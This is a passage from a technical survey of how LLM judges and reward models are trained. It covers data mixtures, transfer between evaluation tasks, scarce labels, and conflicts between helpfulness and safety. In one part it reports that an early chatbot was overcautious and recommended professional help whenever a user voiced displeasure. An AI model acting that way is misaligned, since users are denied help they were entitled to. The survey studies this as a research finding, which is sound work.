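p_e = min(n_e, 65,536) / Σ min(n_d, 65,536)

where the sum runs over all tasks. With two invented datasets, the shares are:

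| | Large dataset | Small dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share without the cap | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Share with the cap | 86.8% | 13.2% |

The cap makes the small dataset's share 13 times as large. It doesn't change the ratio between datasets below the limit, so one with 60,000 examples still gets a hundred times the share of one with 600. In HEAP, the same cap would have reduced HellaSwag's share of the training pairs from 65% to about 51%.

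FLAMe was trained for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 960,000 in total. At least four fifths of the judgments therefore went unused, and most of those probably came from the largest datasets.

### Three versions of the mixture

Vu and colleagues trained two more versions to do well on RewardBench, the widely used set of comparisons. FLAMe-RM is FLAMe trained for 50 more steps on an equal mix of four pairwise datasets, which cover chat, mathematics, code and safety. The extra training used only 400 examples (eight per step), all from datasets already in the pool.

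FLAMe-Opt-RM starts again from PaLM-2-24B and trains for 5,000 steps on a reweighted mixture. The weights come from short experiments called tail-patch runs:

1. Train a model on the ordinary mixture, but stop early.
2. Starting from that model, train on one task alone for up to 3,000 steps. Do this separately for every task.
3. Measure the effect on five RewardBench categories: chat, hard chat, mathematics, coding and safety. Rate it +2 for a large and stable gain, +1 for a slight gain, 0 for no clear effect and −1 for a significant loss.
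4. Give tasks with a total rating of at least 5 a weight of 100,000. Add 30,000 for each category in which a task is among the most useful. Give the remaining tasks 3,000.

A task that is helpful in general and especially useful for two categories gets a weight of 160,000, 53 times the minimum. The exceptions are the two best tasks for each of hard chat, coding and safety, which get 200,000.

### Results on new tasks

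The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column gives the highest score among six prompted models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which were current in 2024.

| Benchmark | Base model | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | FLAMe-Opt-RM | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 62.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |
| LLM-AggreFact (support from a document) | 54.8 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
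| SummFeedback (summaries) | 13.3 | 48.0 | 53.1 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaFarm (following instructions) | 52.3 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| RankGen (continuations of a text) | 58.2 | 62.1 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 66.0 |
| CoPoet (poems) | 54.2 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| ContrSearch (continuations of a text) | 46.0 | 69.9 | 57.5 | 48.7 | 57.5 |
| HHH Alignment | 85.5 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 94.6 |
| Dipper (paraphrases) | 48.3 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 48.3 | 50.6 |
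| LitTrans (literary translations) | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 72.7 |
| LFQAEval (long answers) | 70.3 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 69.5 | 77.0 |
| HelpSteer (in the training pool) | 20.0 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 35.9 | 41.3 |

On the eleven benchmarks outside the training pool, average accuracy rose from 55.3% for the base model to 67.3% for FLAMe, slightly above GPT-4's 65.6%. RewardBench, LLM-AggreFact, SummFeedback and ContrSearch account for 82% of the rise. Accuracy on the other seven rose by an average of 3.4 points, with no improvement on paraphrases and a slight drop on poems.

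Prompted models beat all three versions of FLAMe on HHH Alignment, paraphrases, literary translations and long answers. Vu and colleagues suggest that the developers of the proprietary models may have optimized them for some of these abilities. They report that FLAMe led on 8 of the 12 benchmarks, but they count the best of the three versions on each. Plain FLAMe beat every prompted model on five. Most tasks had no more than 256 test examples, which gives a sampling error of about 3 points, so some of these leads could be due to chance.

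Some of the largest gains are also hard to interpret. The training pool already included pairwise ratings from SummFeedback's source, and only the pointwise ratings were new, so this benchmark mostly tests a new format. In one part of LLM-AggreFact, the base model correctly answered 28.9% of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia claims, far worse than guessing. FLAMe correctly answered 77.7%, but some of that gain may come from correcting the base model's tendency to give one answer too often.

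The score on RewardBench's reasoning category rose from 45.2% to 94.7%. Vu and colleagues found that the longer answer is the better one in only 6.5% of the category's mathematics pairs, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer would be right on more than 90% of them.

### What the tail-patch runs show

Training on the same data in different proportions raised accuracy on hard chat from 66.2% to 77.0%, with about one twenty-fourth as many training examples. Some of the ordinary mixture was therefore of little use for that category.

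The new weights worked better on RewardBench than on other tests. Compared with plain FLAMe, accuracy fell by 21.2 points on ContrSearch, almost to the base model's level, and by 12.5 points on HelpSteer. It rose by 7.4 points on RankGen, which, like ContrSearch, concerns continuations of a text. A training task's usefulness thus depends on the target test, although shorter training may explain some of the losses. Vu and colleagues had found that RewardBench scores were only weakly related to scores on their other tests. Because RewardBench has no separate development set, they also tuned the weights on RewardBench itself, so the 87.0% is not a result on unseen data.

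FLAMe-RM got most of the same improvement with only 400 extra examples. They raised its accuracy on hard chat to 75.7%, so plain FLAMe probably had most of the necessary skill already. But accuracy on ContrSearch fell from 69.9% to 57.5%. The published percentages fit a test set of 113 pairs, which would mean that FLAMe-RM judged 14 fewer pairs correctly.

Vu and colleagues do not report which tasks were rated harmful or how many there were. A harmful rating would also be ambiguous, because a model that trains on one task alone for 3,000 steps may forget others, even if the same task would do no harm as a small part of a mixture. The runs also take a lot of compute. At 3,000 steps for each of 102 tasks, they total 306,000 steps, ten times the length of FLAMe's own training, though they could use a smaller model. Other methods use less compute to predict which tasks help each other.

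### FARE and five kinds of judging

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, built Salesforce's FARE judges mainly for reasoning, including mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Their 2.5 million examples cover five kinds of judging:

- choosing the better of two answers
- finding the wrong step in a solution
- checking an answer against a reference answer
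- checking an answer without a reference
- rating a single answer

About 1.4 million examples come from existing datasets with labels from people or strong models. Xu and colleagues generated the rest by inserting errors into correct tool calls, or by having 12 models answer questions with known solutions and sorting the answers into right and wrong.

These labels contain verdicts but usually no reasoning, so the judge has to produce its own. Training runs in rounds:

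1. The judge writes four judgments for each example in a new batch.
2. A program keeps one judgment with the correct verdict, chosen at random. If all four verdicts are wrong, it drops the example.
3. The judge trains on the judgments that remain, and the next round begins with the updated judge.

This method, called rejection sampling, is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute. The 8-billion-parameter judge used 50,000 examples per round for about 50 rounds, and the 20-billion-parameter judge used 250,000 per round for about 10 rounds.

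Xu and colleagues gave every batch the same proportions of the five kinds of judging, but the filter changes those proportions. A judge that guessed at random four times would reach the correct verdict at least once for 94% of pairs and 59% of ratings on a five-point scale. For a ten-step solution, where the error may be in any step or absent, it would do so 32% of the time. Real judges do better, but the filter still removes more examples from the tasks they most often get wrong. It also keeps poor reasoning that happens to end in the right verdict, and this is most likely in pairwise judging.

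The table compares each FARE judge with the model it started from. For the smaller judge, this was Qwen3-8B-Base after brief training on another model's judgments, and for the larger one it was gpt-oss-20B.

| Benchmark | 8B start | FARE-8B | 20B start | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (reasoning) | 48.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 40.6 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
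| RM-Bench (resisting style) | 78.1 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| When2Call (tool use) | 59.7 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| ProcessBench (finding wrong steps) | 38.3 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| VerifyBench-Hard (checking against a reference) | 72.6 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 |

FARE-8B and FARE-20B both improved on every benchmark, and FARE-20B beat trained judges with 70 billion parameters on JudgeBench. The gains were largest for tool use and finding wrong steps. The training pool includes pairs from the same source as When2Call, the tool-use benchmark, so the tool-use gain is closer to a result on held-out items than on a held-out task. But FARE-8B was about a point less accurate than the standard chat version of Qwen3-8B on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench.

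### What the FARE experiments varied

Xu and colleagues did not remove any kind of judging or subject area from the pool to see what it contributed. Among other things, they varied the share of examples in which the judge gives its verdict without an explanation. Raising this share from 30% to 70% changed the average on the five pairwise benchmarks by less than 2 points. FARE-8B's ProcessBench score ranged from 52.1 to 58.0 with no steady trend.

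They also sorted each batch so that the judge trained first on the easiest examples, those it had judged correctly most often. For the 8B judge, this raised the ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0 but slightly lowered the pairwise average, from 61.5 to 61.1.

As training went on, the judges became more likely to choose the same answer regardless of the order in which the two answers appeared. For the 8B judge, this consistency rose from 72.6% to 82.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the amount of data, but the judge had also trained for longer. Repeating a smaller dataset for the same number of steps would separate the two explanations.

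Single ratings made up the smallest share of the pool. Even so, FARE-8B's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.61 and 0.62 on two test sets, close to the 0.60 and 0.65 of LMUnit-8B, the best small judge in the comparison. A judge trained only on ratings might still have done better.

### A strong generalist and measured transfer

The gain of a pooled judge over its base model has two parts:

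A_pooled − A_base = (A_specialist − A_base) + (A_pooled − A_specialist)

Here A is accuracy on one task. The first part is the gain from training on the task's own labels alone, and the second is transfer. FLAMe gained 28.4 points on HelpSteer, from 20.0% to 48.4%, but the published results don't show whether transfer was positive or negative. Transfer was +3.4 points if a specialist trained on the same HelpSteer labels would have scored 45%, and −3.6 points if it would have scored 52%.

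FLAMe and FARE are good evidence that one model can learn many evaluation tasks and still do well on most of them, which is simpler than maintaining a hundred specialized models. FLAMe's average gain over its base model on held-out tasks also suggests that judging skills carry over to new tasks, though it doesn't show that a pool of 102 tasks was necessary. Pooling also doesn't guarantee success on new tasks. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pooled judge of images did worse than its untrained base model when the format changed.

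As with SFR-Judge, beating other developers' specialists doesn't measure transfer. The closest test in the FARE experiments is the comparison with ActPRM-7B, a specialist in finding wrong steps in mathematics. FARE's training pool includes the dataset used to train ActPRM-7B, yet the specialist scored 76.0 on ProcessBench and FARE-8B, the smaller FARE judge, scored 63.5. Pooling may not be the cause of the gap, because ActPRM-7B scores each step directly instead of writing a judgment.

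Xu and colleagues trained FARE-20B further on 15,000 pairs of programs. FARE-20B was already 11.7 points more accurate than gpt-oss-20B at judging the quality of software tests, and the extra training added another 10.5 points. They did not train gpt-oss-20B on the same pairs, so it is unclear how much the large pool contributed to the final result. FLAMe-RM lacks the same control, which would be a PaLM-2-24B trained only on FLAMe-RM's four datasets.

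### Pooled judges with specialists for comparison

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained code judges of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. (An older judge of single answers has the same name.) The judges assess correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Paul and colleagues expected simple pooling to cause interference between these criteria, so they included written principles for each one in the judge's input. They report minimal interference with this method. This is evidence that pooling need not do much harm, but it doesn't show that the criteria help each other.

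*Visual-ERM* (2026) compares a pooled judge with specialists, but for images such as charts and tables. The specialists did well mainly on their own kind of image, while the pooled judge did well on all three kinds. The paper reports no obvious negative transfer and suggests that skills such as recognizing layout errors carry over from tables to charts.

The clearest comparison for text is much smaller. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 pairs of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. Native speakers graded both answers in each pair from 1 to 5 on one of four criteria: fluency, tone, localized tone (whether the style fits the local culture) and localized factuality (whether the answer is correct about local matters). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on each criterion separately and on all four together. The judge grades both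 answers, and preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which its grades imply the same win, loss or tie as the human grades.

| Criterion | Macro-F1: base | Specialist | Pooled | Preference accuracy: base | Specialist | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 32.2 | 37.1 | 35.7 | 55.9 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| Tone | 43.1 | 46.2 | 46.8 | 66.8 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| Localized tone | 32.8 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 60.5 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
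| Localized factuality | 22.6 | 23.1 | 20.6 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 38.9 |

Pooling helped slightly with localized tone on both measures and hurt localized factuality on both. Results for fluency and tone were mixed. The differences are small. The 3.3-point loss in preference accuracy on factuality corresponds to 12 of 368 test pairs, and the other three differences in preference accuracy correspond to between 3 and 7 pairs each. On average, the pooled judge scored 0.6 points below the specialists on macro-F1 and 0.8 points below on preference accuracy.

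Localized factuality was also the only criterion for which training on its own labels barely helped. Judging whether an answer about a local holiday is correct requires facts that a small model may not have, and a few thousand grades don't supply them. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving the judge a search tool instead.

Much of what the judges learned applied across criteria. On the whole test set, macro-F1 was 35.5 for the base model and 39.4 for the pooled judge. A judge trained only on tone reached 38.6, achieving more than three quarters of that gain. It may have learned how the human graders used the five-point scale, which all four criteria share.

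## When a criterion has few labels

A developer who wants to judge text on a new criterion often has only a few hundred or a few thousand labels for it. Data from other tasks should help most in this situation. In HEAP, a task's size was only weakly related to its gain, but the tasks also differed in many other ways. A cleaner test keeps the target task fixed and varies the number of labels.

A developer can use data from the other tasks in three ways: by training on all tasks at once, by training on the other tasks first and then tuning the judge on the target, or by using no target labels. Most experiments that vary the number of labels test the second approach.

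### Learning from forum votes first

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced preference model pretraining. It adds a stage between a model's ordinary language training and its training on the target labels. In this stage the judge learns from public records of what people preferred:

- **Stack Exchange**, a group of question-and-answer sites: 5.8 million pairs of answers with different numbers of votes
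- **Reddit**: 1.1 million pairs of comments with different numbers of votes
- **Wikipedia**: 1.4 million pairs made up of a vandalized passage and its restored version

Askell and colleagues then tuned the judges separately on each of seven target tasks: comparing summaries, HellaSwag and five tests of moral judgment. With 500 target pairs, the extra stage clearly raised average accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but it did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

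The form of the forum data also mattered more when labels were scarce. Askell and colleagues found that pretraining judges on a cruder good-or-bad distinction worked better than pretraining them on the rankings given by votes. From each pair in which answer A had more votes than answer B, they made two comparisons, one in which A marked "good" beats A marked "bad" and one in which B marked "bad" beats B marked "good". After tuning, judges pretrained on these comparisons were on average about 5 points more accurate with 500 target pairs, and 2 points more accurate with 5,000, than judges pretrained on the rankings.

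A likely reason is that a judge has to unlearn a ranking that doesn't fit the new criterion. Askell and colleagues tested this idea with 676 meaningless symbols in a random order. They pretrained judges on versions of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 pairs of symbols swapped, then tuned them on the original order. Judges pretrained on versions with more swaps needed more tuning examples. With enough swaps, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. Real criteria can conflict in the same way, as fluency and consistency do for the two summaries of the royal guard's fall.

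Pretraining could also do harm if the judge was trained only to choose between texts. With very few target labels, judges pretrained this way did better than others, but they fell behind as labels were added. The problem disappeared when the judge was also trained to write the better text of each pair. Askell and colleagues suspect that a judge trained only to choose relies on shallow clues such as length, which don't carry over to new tasks.

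### Tuning on 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 preferences

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team repeated the idea on a larger scale. They pretrained judges on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, then tuned them on one of three preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000). For comparison, they tuned the same base models without the Stack Exchange pretraining.

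They tested the judges on 18 sets of comparisons. The objective tests have known right answers, for example in mathematics and code. The adversarial tests contain well-written answers with hidden flaws. The subjective tests use the preferences of chatbot users or of GPT-4, and the safety tests concern harmful requests. These are the average gains from the forum stage in percentage points of accuracy, after a correction for answer length and formatting:

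| Tests | 72B: 7,000 | 72B: 100,000 | 72B: 800,000 | 7B: 7,000 | 7B: 100,000 | 7B: 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8) | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Adversarial (3) | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Subjective (3) | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Safety (4) | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| All 18 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

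For the 72B judge, the gain from the forum stage almost vanished at 800,000 pairs. For the 7B judge, it halved between 7,000 and 100,000 pairs and then stayed about the same. At 7,000 pairs, the forum stage substituted for many more labeled pairs. The 72B judge averaged 81.3% with the stage and 7,000 pairs. Without the stage, it averaged 79.6% when tuned on 100,000 pairs and 82.0% when tuned on 800,000.

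The three datasets differ in content and quality as well as size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels. The tests also come from other benchmarks, so they measure how well a tuned judge performs on new comparisons, whereas Askell and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out items from the target task.

Much of the smaller judge's gain probably came from losing a preference for long answers. At 7,000 pairs, its gain on the adversarial tests was 14.7 points without the correction for style and 4.8 points with it.

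Tuning also erased some of what the judge had learned from the forum. Before tuning, it was right about 90% of the time on an adversarial test in which one chat answer contains a factual error. After tuning, the 72B judge's accuracy was between 79% and 85%, about the same as without the forum stage. *WorldPM* mentions no replay of forum pairs during tuning, though replay prevented this kind of forgetting in *MetricX-24*.

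The choice of forum mattered more than the topic. 7B judges trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum scored 84.4% on RewardBench when the forum was Stack Exchange, 77.0% when it was Reddit and 69.0% when it was Quora. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone gave 83.3%, even though most of RewardBench is about other subjects. Training data that resembles the target task can still help. Askell and colleagues found that pretraining on pairs of one human-written and one machine-written comment transferred better to HellaSwag than pretraining on pairs of human-written comments, perhaps because a machine also wrote HellaSwag's false endings.

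### Varying the labels for one task

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained a judge to write two answers to a prompt, which requires no ratings, and then trained it on 400,000 general preferences. They then tuned it for one task, judging summaries, on between 0 and 10,000 comparisons. With 3,000 comparisons, it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a judge trained from scratch on all 92,000. The general data included summaries, however, so the judge had probably learned from some summary preferences before this tuning.

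A second experiment left out the general preferences. The judge practiced writing answers on 100,000 unrated pairs and then went straight to 5,000 summary comparisons:

| Text used for writing practice | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General, without summaries | 67.4 |
| General, with some summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Practice on summaries helped most, but practice on other text gave more than half as much benefit. None of this practice involved ratings, so part of what looks like transfer between evaluation tasks may come from more exposure to the kind of text being judged. In addition, 56.5% is suspiciously low for a judge with 5,000 labels, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

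### From a handful of labels to a thousand

Tuning a judge on fewer than about a thousand labels can make it worse. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) describes a model that checks whether a stored answer fits a new query, a task close to judging relevance. On one dataset of search queries, tuning on up to 500 examples lowered the model's performance, and tuning helped only with 1,000. On another dataset, tuning did no harm at any of these sizes. The paper suggests that a small dataset can disrupt what the model already knows without providing enough examples to improve on it.

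A safer option is to leave the judge's parameters alone and use the labels to correct its scores. For instance, a few labels are enough to show that a judge always scores a point too high. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that simple statistical corrections like this consistently beat a prompted judge's raw verdicts when labels were few, while putting rated examples in the prompt did poorly. In *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), a correction fitted to 100 items had an error within 0.011 of what it had when fitted to all the data, on each of three datasets. Choosing the settings took additional labels, so the total number used was higher than 100.

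Even four labels can be useful. The judges in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) are computer programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised their agreement with human assessors by 0.096 to 0.166, and more than half of the gain came from the first four, one for each grade. The labels likely help because written guidelines don't specify exactly where assessors draw the line between two grades. Some of what a judge learns from labels is how raters use the scale, and it needs few examples to learn that. This fits the *MENLO* result, in which a judge trained only on tone achieved most of the pooled judge's gain on all four criteria.

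Borrowed judges can also cause overfitting. *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes a method that combines several automatic evaluators by fitting a regression to human labels. Performance leveled off at about 80 labels on all three datasets. With 10 or 20 labels on an unfamiliar task, evaluators created for the task did better alone than when combined with a bank of existing ones. A regression on so few labels can't reliably identify which of many evaluators are useful.

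### Training on everything at once

Simultaneous pooling has a different weakness, which is that a small dataset can get lost. Suppose a new criterion has 1,000 labels and another task has 1,000,000. If each example appears once, the new criterion makes up 0.1% of the training data. To raise its share to s, the developer has to repeat each of its n labels

k = sN / ((1 − s)n)

times for every pass over the N other examples. A share of 10% takes about 111 repeats, enough for a large model to memorize the labels. A size cap like FLAMe's, which would count the large task as 65,536 examples, brings this down to about 7.

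Meng and colleagues found that mixing in other tasks helps most when the target task has few labels. This suggests that pooling can still be worthwhile, but they studied general language tasks, and there is little direct evidence for judges. The best-known comparison that mentions scarce resources, in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), addresses a different question.

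Hercule is a judge with 8 billion parameters, trained to score answers in six languages from 1 to 5 with the help of an English reference answer. The study compares a separate judge for each language, one judge trained on all six, and two ways of merging the separate judges. The table gives agreement with the intended scores as weighted kappa, the same kind of measure as for the essay judges. TIES is a merging method that resolves conflicting changes to the parameters.

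| Language | Separate | Pooled | Merged by averaging | Merged with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| German | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| French | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Hindi | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Telugu | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Urdu | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Pooling lowered agreement in every language. Merging did about as well as separate training in German, French and Hindi, but worse in Bengali and Telugu and slightly worse in Urdu. Merging generally beat pooling, but in Telugu the pooled judge beat both merged ones, and in Bengali it beat the one merged with TIES. Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that separate judges are still best for low-resource languages.

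"Low-resource" describes the languages here, not the judging data. Models such as Llama 3.1, Hercule's base, learn from far less text in Telugu than in French, but every language had the same 100,000 training examples, which GPT-4o had translated from one English dataset. No language was outnumbered in the pool, and pooling only repeated the same judgments in other languages, so the separate judges had little to gain from it. All the methods used the same total computing time, so the pooled judge's losses probably don't come from a shorter training run, though its other settings may have suited it less well.

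Telugu also had a problem that more labels would not solve. The model splits Telugu words into so many pieces that about 20% of the examples exceeded its length limit, compared with about 5% in Bengali.

### Judging without labels for the target

Doddapaneni and colleagues also tested each separate judge on the other five languages. The first row below averages the five judges that had no training examples in the test language, and the last row is a judge trained on the original English data:

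| Training | Bengali | German | French | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another of the six languages | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| The test language | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

In German, French and Hindi, a judge trained on another language did almost as well as one trained on the language itself. In Bengali and Telugu, where the base model's knowledge is weaker, labels in the language itself raised the score by 0.10 or more. English data transferred less well in every language. The score of 0.08 in Hindi is so low that it may reflect unusable output rather than poor judgment.

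These judges had already been trained on the criteria, but not in the new language. Results are more mixed when the criteria are new. Before any tuning, WorldPM tracked how well its forum-trained judges predicted other people's preferences as the number of forum pairs grew. On six objective tests, the 72B judge kept improving, the 7B judge improved on some and the 1.5B on none. On three subjective tests, more forum data did not help a judge of any size and sometimes made it worse.

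The researchers suspect that the forum data conflicts with other preference data over style. Early in training, the judge was right on 82% of forum pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. Further training raised the second figure, so the judge came to rely less on length. Chatbot users and GPT-4 often favor longer answers, so this change would make the judge less accurate at predicting their preferences. But correcting for length and formatting hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, whose raters followed detailed guidelines, and more forum data didn't help there either. Length is therefore at most part of the explanation. Forum votes may reflect different criteria from the ones HelpSteer2's raters applied.

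A correction learned for one criterion can work for another if the labels come from the same raters. In *Human-Residual Steering*, a module fitted to SummEval's fluency ratings had an error of 0.201 on consistency, compared with 0.199 for a module fitted to the consistency ratings. The same experts had rated both criteria on the same scale. Modules fitted to HelpSteer2 or Topical-Chat made the judge worse on several SummEval criteria. Averaged over seven tasks, modules fitted to other labels still improved on the uncorrected judge, but their error was 0.850, compared with 0.473 for modules fitted to the target's own labels.

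## Helpfulness, safety, mathematics and code: judges for aims that conflict

Labels for one criterion are most useful for another when the same texts tend to do well on both. Chatbot developers also need judges for criteria that can conflict, where a text that does well on one may do badly on another. They use reward models, judges whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A reward model's errors do more harm than errors in evaluation, because the chatbot learns to write whatever the reward model overrates.

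*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chatbots, gives two examples of conflicting verdicts. In one, a user asked how a Ponzi scheme operates and how the masterminds set it up, and the chatbot explained the steps. Meta's reward model for helpfulness scored the answer 0.98 out of 1, while its reward model for safety scored it 0.21. In the other, a user asked how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the chatbot's refusal scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. The aims conflict when a request is harmful, because the better an answer serves the user, the less safe it is, but a good answer to an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, can satisfy both.

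### One reward model for both aims

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied this conflict at Anthropic by collecting preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful reply, which the reward model then learned to score lower.

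Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They varied the training data from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one aim did much worse than guessing on the other because they consistently preferred the wrong reply. For example, a judge that rewards help will prefer a reply that assists with a harmful request.

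Reward models trained on a mixture learned both aims, although the input didn't specify which one applied. This is usually clear from the request, so the labels don't contradict each other as the two ratings of the "camera" summary do. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model in effect sorts requests into ordinary and harmful ones and scores the reply accordingly.

Larger models were more accurate on both aims and less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. A separate experiment supports their explanation. They built a detector that measures how far a request is from ordinary requests in a language model's internal representation. With the largest model, the detector scored a random request from the harmlessness data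 as more unusual than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time. Detectors built on smaller models separated the two less well.

The experiment doesn't isolate negative transfer, because the total number of comparisons was fixed. An even mixture contains 21,000 comparisons for each aim, half as many as a specialist gets. If a judge trained on this mixture does worse than the specialist, the cause could be fewer labels for that aim, interference between the aims, or both.

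Most pairs of criteria may not conflict in this way. Bai and colleagues also trained reward models on a mixture of their data and comparisons of summaries, and the large models did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

Good accuracy on both aims did not guarantee a balanced chatbot. Early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, since refusing is an easy way to score well on a harmful request. The reward model's training data also included many examples of replies to avoid, but few of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Using more helpfulness prompts in the chatbot's training partly solved the problem.

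### Why Meta trained two reward models

Meta cites this tension as its reason for training separate reward models for Llama 2. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, with different guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and tested each reward model on both kinds. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent:

| Reward model | Helpfulness test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 62.8 |
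| Safety | 56.2 | 64.5 |

The safety model scores 7.0 points below the helpfulness model on helpfulness, but the helpfulness model scores only 1.7 points below the safety model on safety. Neither is a true specialist, because half of the helpfulness model's training data came from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets, and 10% of the safety model's data was helpfulness comparisons.

The helpfulness model probably did so well on the safety data because most of the pairs don't require telling safe replies from unsafe ones, and general quality may decide many of them. The preferred reply was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of the pairs, while both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. The safety model was right on 94.3% of the pairs with one safe reply, 56.9% of those with two and 59.9% of those with none. Meta found that the 10% of helpfulness data especially improved the safety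 model's accuracy on pairs where both replies were safe. Training on one aim can thus improve judgments of a conflicting aim on examples where the two don't conflict.

Meta argues that two models make the task easier, because a single model would also have to learn to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones. The accuracies don't show that two models were necessary, because Meta reports no single model tuned for both aims, and the helpfulness model already comes close to being one.

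Meta also added about 1.5 million public comparisons, roughly a million of them from Stack Exchange. It says it observed no negative transfer from these datasets, but gives no figures. Meta kept the datasets because they might help the reward models generalize and make the models' weaknesses harder for the chatbot to exploit.

With two reward models, the developer has to decide how to combine the scores. Meta used this rule:

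reward = safety score, if the prompt is flagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

The Ponzi answer's safety score of 0.21 is above the 0.15 threshold, so it would earn its helpfulness score of 0.98 unless the prompt was flagged. Such cases are common, since the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe replies on Meta's safety test, and catching the rest depends on the flags. Using two reward models lets the developer set and change the trade-off between helpfulness and safety directly, whereas a single model learns it from its data.

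### Mathematics, code and safety in one judge

More recent reward models often write a critique before their verdict, and they cover more than helpfulness and safety. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained judges of this kind on 74,086 pairs of answers, about a third each from mathematics, code and safety. For mathematics, a judge has to verify each step; for code, it has to work out what a program does; and for safety, it has to recognize what the user intends.

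The usual method is mixed reinforcement learning, which rewards one judge for correct verdicts on the combined data. Su and colleagues argue that it causes a "seesaw effect", in which gains in one domain come with losses in another. Their main evidence is accuracy on RewardBench, in percent:

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.89 | 86.58 | 86.79 |
| Mathematics | 68.92 | 96.42 | 91.57 |
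| Mathematics and code | 67.97 | 93.96 | 93.39 |
| All three | 82.16 | 92.62 | 93.80 |

The last three rows of the original table, labelled "+Math", "+Code" and "+Safety", show judges trained on a growing mixture of domains, not on one domain each. The last row is identical to the results that Su and colleagues give elsewhere for the judge trained on all three domains. The drops in the table are differences from the row above.

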